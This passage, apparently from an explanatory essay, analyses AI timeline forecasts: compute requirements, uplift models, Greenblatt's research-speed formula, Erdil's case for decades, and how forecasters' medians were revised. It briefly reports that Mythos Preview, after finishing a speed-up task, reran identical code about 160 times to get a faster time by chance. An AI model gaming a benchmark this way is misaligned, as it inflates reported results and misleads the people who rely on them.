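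The answers from METR's respondents imply slower growth. Their answers for March 2025 and March 2026 give a doubling time of about seven months, and their forecast for 2027 gives 20 months. If the speed-up started at 2x and doubled every 20 months, the automated coder would be seven years away. Most of these respondents didn't work at a leading AI company, and people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so their forecast deserves little weight. Still, the five-month doubling time rests mostly on personal judgement.

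One reader of the update questioned the target, because a very good assistant could produce a 20x uplift without being an automated coder. If AI does 95% of coding instantly and people must still do the other 5%, the uplift is 20x, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns to do every coding task. That assumption is reasonable, but measuring uplift can't confirm it, and the last few percent could take longer than the simple calculation allows.

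### What the update changed

The AI Futures Project describes its new forecasts as slightly earlier than those it made in April, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028.

The compute requirement is also fairly close to the time-horizon method's. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, 21 months add about 1.8 OOMs. Counted from Claude Opus 4.6, released half a year before the update, the requirement is 2.3 OOMs. The time-horizon method gives 3.7 OOMs for a threshold of one year if the horizon doubles steadily every four months, and less if its growth speeds up. If the ECI keeps rising from its current level at its current rate, the uplift calculation implies a score of around 188 for the automated coder.

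Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident in it. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share one model of how quickly effective compute grows, and the same few people chose the inputs for all three, already knowing roughly when they expected the automated coder to arrive. With growth of five to seven times a year, for example, the revenue method agrees with the 21 months only if the forecaster guesses that revenue at the milestone will be 17 to 31 times what it is now. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing values, but may have been biased without noticing. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

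The forecasters also disagreed with some of the model's results. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, a first-time contributor of a forecast, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. He thought that AI's unreliable reasoning and imperfect obedience might become the main obstacle, in which case uplift would grow more slowly than its trend.

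The meaning of the dates also changed slightly. The team had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for events such as government intervention. From August, every forecast assumes that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so the milestone may come later than forecast even if the model is right.

### From faster coding to faster research

Coding is only part of research, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's rough formula, the speed of research on algorithms is

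research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the speed-up in all human labour and C is the growth in compute for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If only labour doubles, it goes 1.46 times as fast. Greenblatt also assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so only two-thirds of the progress speeds up.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt thinks a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 is somewhat plausible, and the table shows how much faster overall AI progress becomes with each value.

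| Speed-up in labour | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x (from Anthropic's code) | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 4x (Anthropic's poll) | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| Labour speed-up that doubles progress | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

Most of the dispute over whether experiment compute limits research concerns the last row. Anthropic has said that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. If it observes 4x, it would need 40x, which fits the formula only with a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, and Anthropic hasn't published the calculation. Kwa uses the same exponents as Greenblatt but puts the doubling point at about 3.5x, rather than 5.3x, because he counts only research, not the third of progress that comes from larger training runs.

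There is some evidence that AI uses experiments badly. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model was asked to make some code faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a faster time by chance. Greenblatt gave AI agents a research problem that people had already worked on heavily. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a bit over a week, but they chose poor ideas and wasted time waiting for large numbers of runs. If AI needs more compute per useful result than human researchers do, a formula based on human researchers overestimates the benefit of AI labour.

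Redwood Research, by contrast, thinks that much progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would still speed up progress a lot. Kwa adds that compute is also growing, by his estimate threefold a year. By Greenblatt's formula, this multiplies research speed by about 1.6 each year even if labour gets no faster.

### Has research itself sped up?

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for well-defined experiments. In one of its tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

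The results for judgement are weaker. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

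In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview couldn't compress two years of AI progress into one, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's models had improved faster than their earlier trend, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI's help with research. Kwa quotes the system card as putting the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling. The company based this mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

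Outsiders can't check that judgement. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument about its earlier models overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

With Greenblatt's central exponents, even a 4x uplift in labour would speed up AI progress only 1.8 times, so the absence of a doubling doesn't show which uplift figure is right. The same arithmetic applies to the automated coder. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, a coding uplift of 20x makes their labour about 4.5 times as productive and AI progress about 1.9 times as fast. A larger acceleration would need more compute for experiments, or AI that is also good at deciding which experiments to run.

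## Do the revisions point in one direction?

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved their forecast dates much earlier between 2020 and 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs later several times in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. There is much less evidence of how estimates of the compute requirement changed, because few forecasters stated one twice on the same basis.

### The estimates side by side

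| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Base year of algorithms | Requirement | Central date | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020 | about 1e35 FLOP | 2050 | First estimate |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo | Transformative AI | 2020 | 3e29 FLOP | 2029 | Different judgement of similar evidence |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI, lower bar | | | 2040 | Changed milestone |
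| 2023 | Davidson | All cognitive tasks | 2020 | 1e36 FLOP | 2043 | Corrected model |
| 2023 | Barnett | Transformative AI | 2022 | 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP | | New method |
| February 2025 | Crox | All cognitive tasks | 2022 | 2e32 FLOP | about 2030 | New evidence on growth, new guess at the requirement |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | | | 2030 | New method |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland | Automated coder | | | late 2029, early 2032 | Corrected model |
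| February 2026 | Kwa | 99% of AI research | | | 2032 | Simpler model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland | Automated coder | | | mid-2028, mid-2030 | New evidence, and a lower threshold for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland | Automated coder | | | slightly earlier than in April | New method |

The estimated requirements don't fall steadily, even when they are all converted to 2020 algorithms by assuming a threefold efficiency gain each year. They start at 1e35 FLOP, drop to Kokotajlo's 3e29 within a year, and rise to 1e36 in 2023 because Davidson chose a harder milestone. After the same conversion, the middle of Barnett's range and Crox's figure are both between 2e33 and 3e33 FLOP.

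There are too few revisions to show a trend. Crox was the only one to change another forecaster's requirement within the same model and for the same milestone, lowering it by about three or four orders of magnitude. The April 2026 update also implied a lower requirement, although the AI Futures Project didn't publish that requirement in FLOP. Both reductions depended partly on guesses. DeepMind's 2022 finding about training data raised the result of Cotra's formula about tenfold.

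The central dates move from 2050 to 2028, but the milestones also get easier, so the dates are not directly comparable. For example, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and the December model gave early 2032 for the automated coder. Because the automated coder is slightly easier to reach, the real delay was a little longer than the gap between the two dates.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland since 2018

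Medians for AGI give a better comparison, because the milestone changes less. The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past statements:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
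| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

(Kokotajlo's first two medians are guesses based on probabilities he gave for 2040. His figure for November 2020 refers to a "point of no return", which may come before AGI. The April 2026 figures subtract the reported year and a half from those for January.)

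Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, and 40 years of that shift came before the end of 2020. Since August 2021, it has moved two years earlier, about three and a half years later, and then a year and a half earlier, so it is now almost back to its August 2021 value. He changed it to 2027 after joining OpenAI in late 2022. When he changed it to 2028 in February 2025, he credited Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about benchmarks and gaps, but suspected that he found it convincing because pre-training seemed to be slowing down.

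Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the coming years also gives some evidence about his errors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the story as largely correct but lists three misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen.

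Lifland moved much further. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. He moved his forecast to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He later moved it to 2038, probably because of GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 update. He thinks his move to 2035 came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Their views are weaker evidence than a benchmark result, since they may have been relying on information he already had.

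### Cotra after 2022

Cotra has published fewer medians since her August 2022 update. In a later exchange with Greenblatt, she described her forecast as a year or two later than his. That put her at a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. These dates are for a milestone substantially easier than the transformative AI of her 2020 report.

Her shorter forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she checked what she had predicted for 2025. She had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and too pessimistic about revenue. She expected the annualized revenue of the leading AI companies to reach $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. (Part of that miss may come from a starting figure that was too low.)

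She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her year-end estimate to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

But she kept her 10% probability that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She would count research as almost fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Other forecasters had told her that 10% seemed high, and the new result made her more comfortable with it. She now saw no solid trend that ruled out automation within the year.

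In August 2022 she had also given about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, with a threshold close to automated AI research. That estimate covered more than four years, while the one from January 2026 covered only one. She had therefore come to see automation in 2026 itself as more likely, even though the earlier years had passed without it.

### When dates moved later

The December 2025 delay was mostly a correction to a model, but it came when many people were losing confidence in fast progress. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that observers found AI agents too unreliable to use in October 2025 and thought GPT-5 had flopped, although its capabilities were on trend. Wiblin, a podcast host, made a video explaining why experts' dates had moved later, but by the time he published it, Claude Opus 4.5 had changed many programmers' minds.

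Wiblin's own forecast for fully automated AI research moved up by about a year between January and July 2026. In January he would have been shocked to see it in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. His reasons included useful agents, faster revenue growth and signs that longer thinking was less expensive than he had feared. AI's poor performance at messy work was a reason to expect automation later.

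Redwood Research records a similar change by Greenblatt, who raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The measured trend explains only part of this change. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had used a doubling time of 170 days to project that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. In 2026 a reader repeated the calculation with a doubling time of 125 days, got February 2029, only about six months sooner, and asked why Greenblatt's median for full automation had moved by two years. Greenblatt answered that he also expected more help from AI and an earlier upward bend in the trend, both of which are harder to measure than a doubling time.

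Larger groups of forecasters haven't changed their estimates in the same way. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Expert panels still have medians in the 2040s or around 2050. These groups define AGI differently from the AI Futures Project, so the gap between their dates doesn't measure disagreement exactly. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's views aren't representative of forecasters in general.

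### Why some forecasters still expect decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He accepted that AI might eventually transform the economy, but he disagreed about which trend to extend and whether automated research could speed it up.

Erdil chose revenue as the most reliable trend. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing without slowing, it would reach that level in 7 to 8 years, but he expected growth to slow. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

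Erdil's forecast depends heavily on how fast revenue is growing when the slowdown begins. Wiblin expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualized revenue of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, a hundredth of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. If revenue doubles in 2027 and its growth then slows as Erdil expected, it reaches the threshold around 2050. If growth instead slows from its expected 2026 pace, which is more than sixfold, revenue reaches the threshold around 2035. (These calculations use the revenue of AI developers, while Erdil used Nvidia's.) Faster growth in 2026 therefore weakens his case for 20 years, but a slowdown could still add many years to a simple extrapolation.

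Erdil also doubted that automating AI research would produce a sudden acceleration. He thought a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that a hugely expanded population of AI researchers would soon run short of data and compute for experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

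His last argument concerns the compute needed to run AI rather than train it. He assumed that AI doing all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. In 20 years, on current trends, a dollar would buy 3e20 FLOP, so spending $10 trillion a year would provide 1e26 FLOP/s. That is about ten times the combined computing power of all human brains, assuming 1e15 FLOP/s each. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together provided only about 4e21 FLOP/s.

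This argument has the same weakness as the 2020 brain anchors, because AI may use computing power more or less efficiently than a brain. Erdil's evidence that the two are about equally efficient was that AI then earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, close to world output per person, and that this figure hadn't grown since ChatGPT's release. According to Wiblin, the cost of renting an H100 then rose by 50% between December 2025 and mid-2026, even though newer chips were available. This suggests that each chip had become more valuable, which weakens Erdil's case.

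Erdil's dates are later still for a broader milestone, US economic growth above 5% a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median as 2055 to 2060.

Evidence from messy work gives more support to long timelines. Wiblin describes a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based manager. The manager handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no strategic planning, and the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. In a new test of a month's office work, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Nobody knows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones. Erdil's dates would be much more plausible if the gap between the two were growing.

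### Why a predictable revision is a mistake

A forecaster who expects to learn something that will make AGI seem nearer should already have moved the date. If she gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 50%, but expects to say 60% on average next year, she has reason to say 60% now. For two possible pieces of news, the rule is

present probability = (chance of A × probability after A) + (chance of B × probability after B)

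Upward and downward revisions needn't be equally common, though. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI keeps improving this year, which would raise the forecaster's probability to 55%, and a 20% chance that it stalls, which would lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but she should expect a small move upwards in most years and an occasional large one downwards. Cotra was in this position in 2020, when she gave an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would work. Each year without a stall was a small reason to move her forecast earlier, so a run of such revisions isn't a sign of bias.

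The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, but not necessarily to the median. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in every year that begins without it, the median is always about six and a half years away. Each year that passes without AGI moves the median a year later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. The width of a forecast can also change predictably. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about the automated coder, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog said that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase if progress was slow.

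People often break the rule by changing their minds too slowly. In 2022 Cotra described an incentive to do this. A large revision makes other people doubt the forecaster's earlier judgement, while a small one preserves the chance that the old view was right. A forecaster who follows this incentive will revise several times in the same direction in response to a single piece of evidence, and an observer could predict the later revisions.

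### Is there a predictable drift?

Lifland's probabilities allow a rough test. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% for transformative AI by 2036, and in July 2022 he gave about 20%. Since December 2024 his median for AGI has been earlier than 2036, so his probability has been above 50%. If his 2021 forecast was sound, the chance that he would ever reach 50% was at most about one in five. When a sound forecaster reaches 50%, AGI arrives by 2036 half the time, so a higher chance of reaching 50% would have required a higher forecast in 2021.

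A one-in-five event is unusual but doesn't prove bias. By the same calculation, Cotra had at most a 30% chance of moving from her 15% in 2020 to 50%. Her later median of 2031 or 2032 was also for an easier milestone. Paul Christiano, who advised on her report, wrote in March 2026 that the world was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines. That presumably means progress had been faster than in about nine out of ten of the futures he had considered.

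These three surprises weren't independent, which makes them weaker evidence that early forecasters systematically expected progress to be too slow. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo for discussions that contributed to her 2022 update, and Lifland thinks that update helped change his mind. Lifland's work with Jurkovic then persuaded Kokotajlo. All of them also saw the same language models improve. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of Cotra's error to one input, algorithmic progress, with a few smaller errors in the same direction. One shared surprise can therefore explain much of the early change in the estimates.

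The order of the revisions gives a second test. In the revisions recorded up to April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier once. Lifland moved his earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier once. Slow updating would produce long runs like these. But if the direction of each move were random, there would still be this few changes of direction about one time in seven for Kokotajlo's number of moves, and nearly one time in four for Lifland's. Some of the moves in late 2025 may also be parts of a single change of mind reported in stages.

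Recent revisions give little basis for predicting the direction of the next one. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the medians in the table have moved both ways since early 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and much of their evidence, so when both revise in the same direction, that is little more evidence than a revision by one of them.

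Delayed publication also accounts for part of the apparent change of view in 2023. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 centred on AGI about 30 years away, and that leaders who disagreed mostly expected it even later. Someone familiar with the foundation agreed with the 30-year figure but replied that its reports differed, since one gave a much later date than Cotra's, while Davidson's gave a much earlier one. An engineer on Davidson's project added that the basic model had existed as a spreadsheet since December 2021.

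The pressure to publish short or long dates has also changed. Another commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy for fear of drawing others into AI development. By 2025, Erdil found that many people in the field treated one to ten years as the default and expected anyone who disagreed to justify their view. If forecasters hid short timelines in 2018 and had to defend long ones in 2025, published dates would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind.
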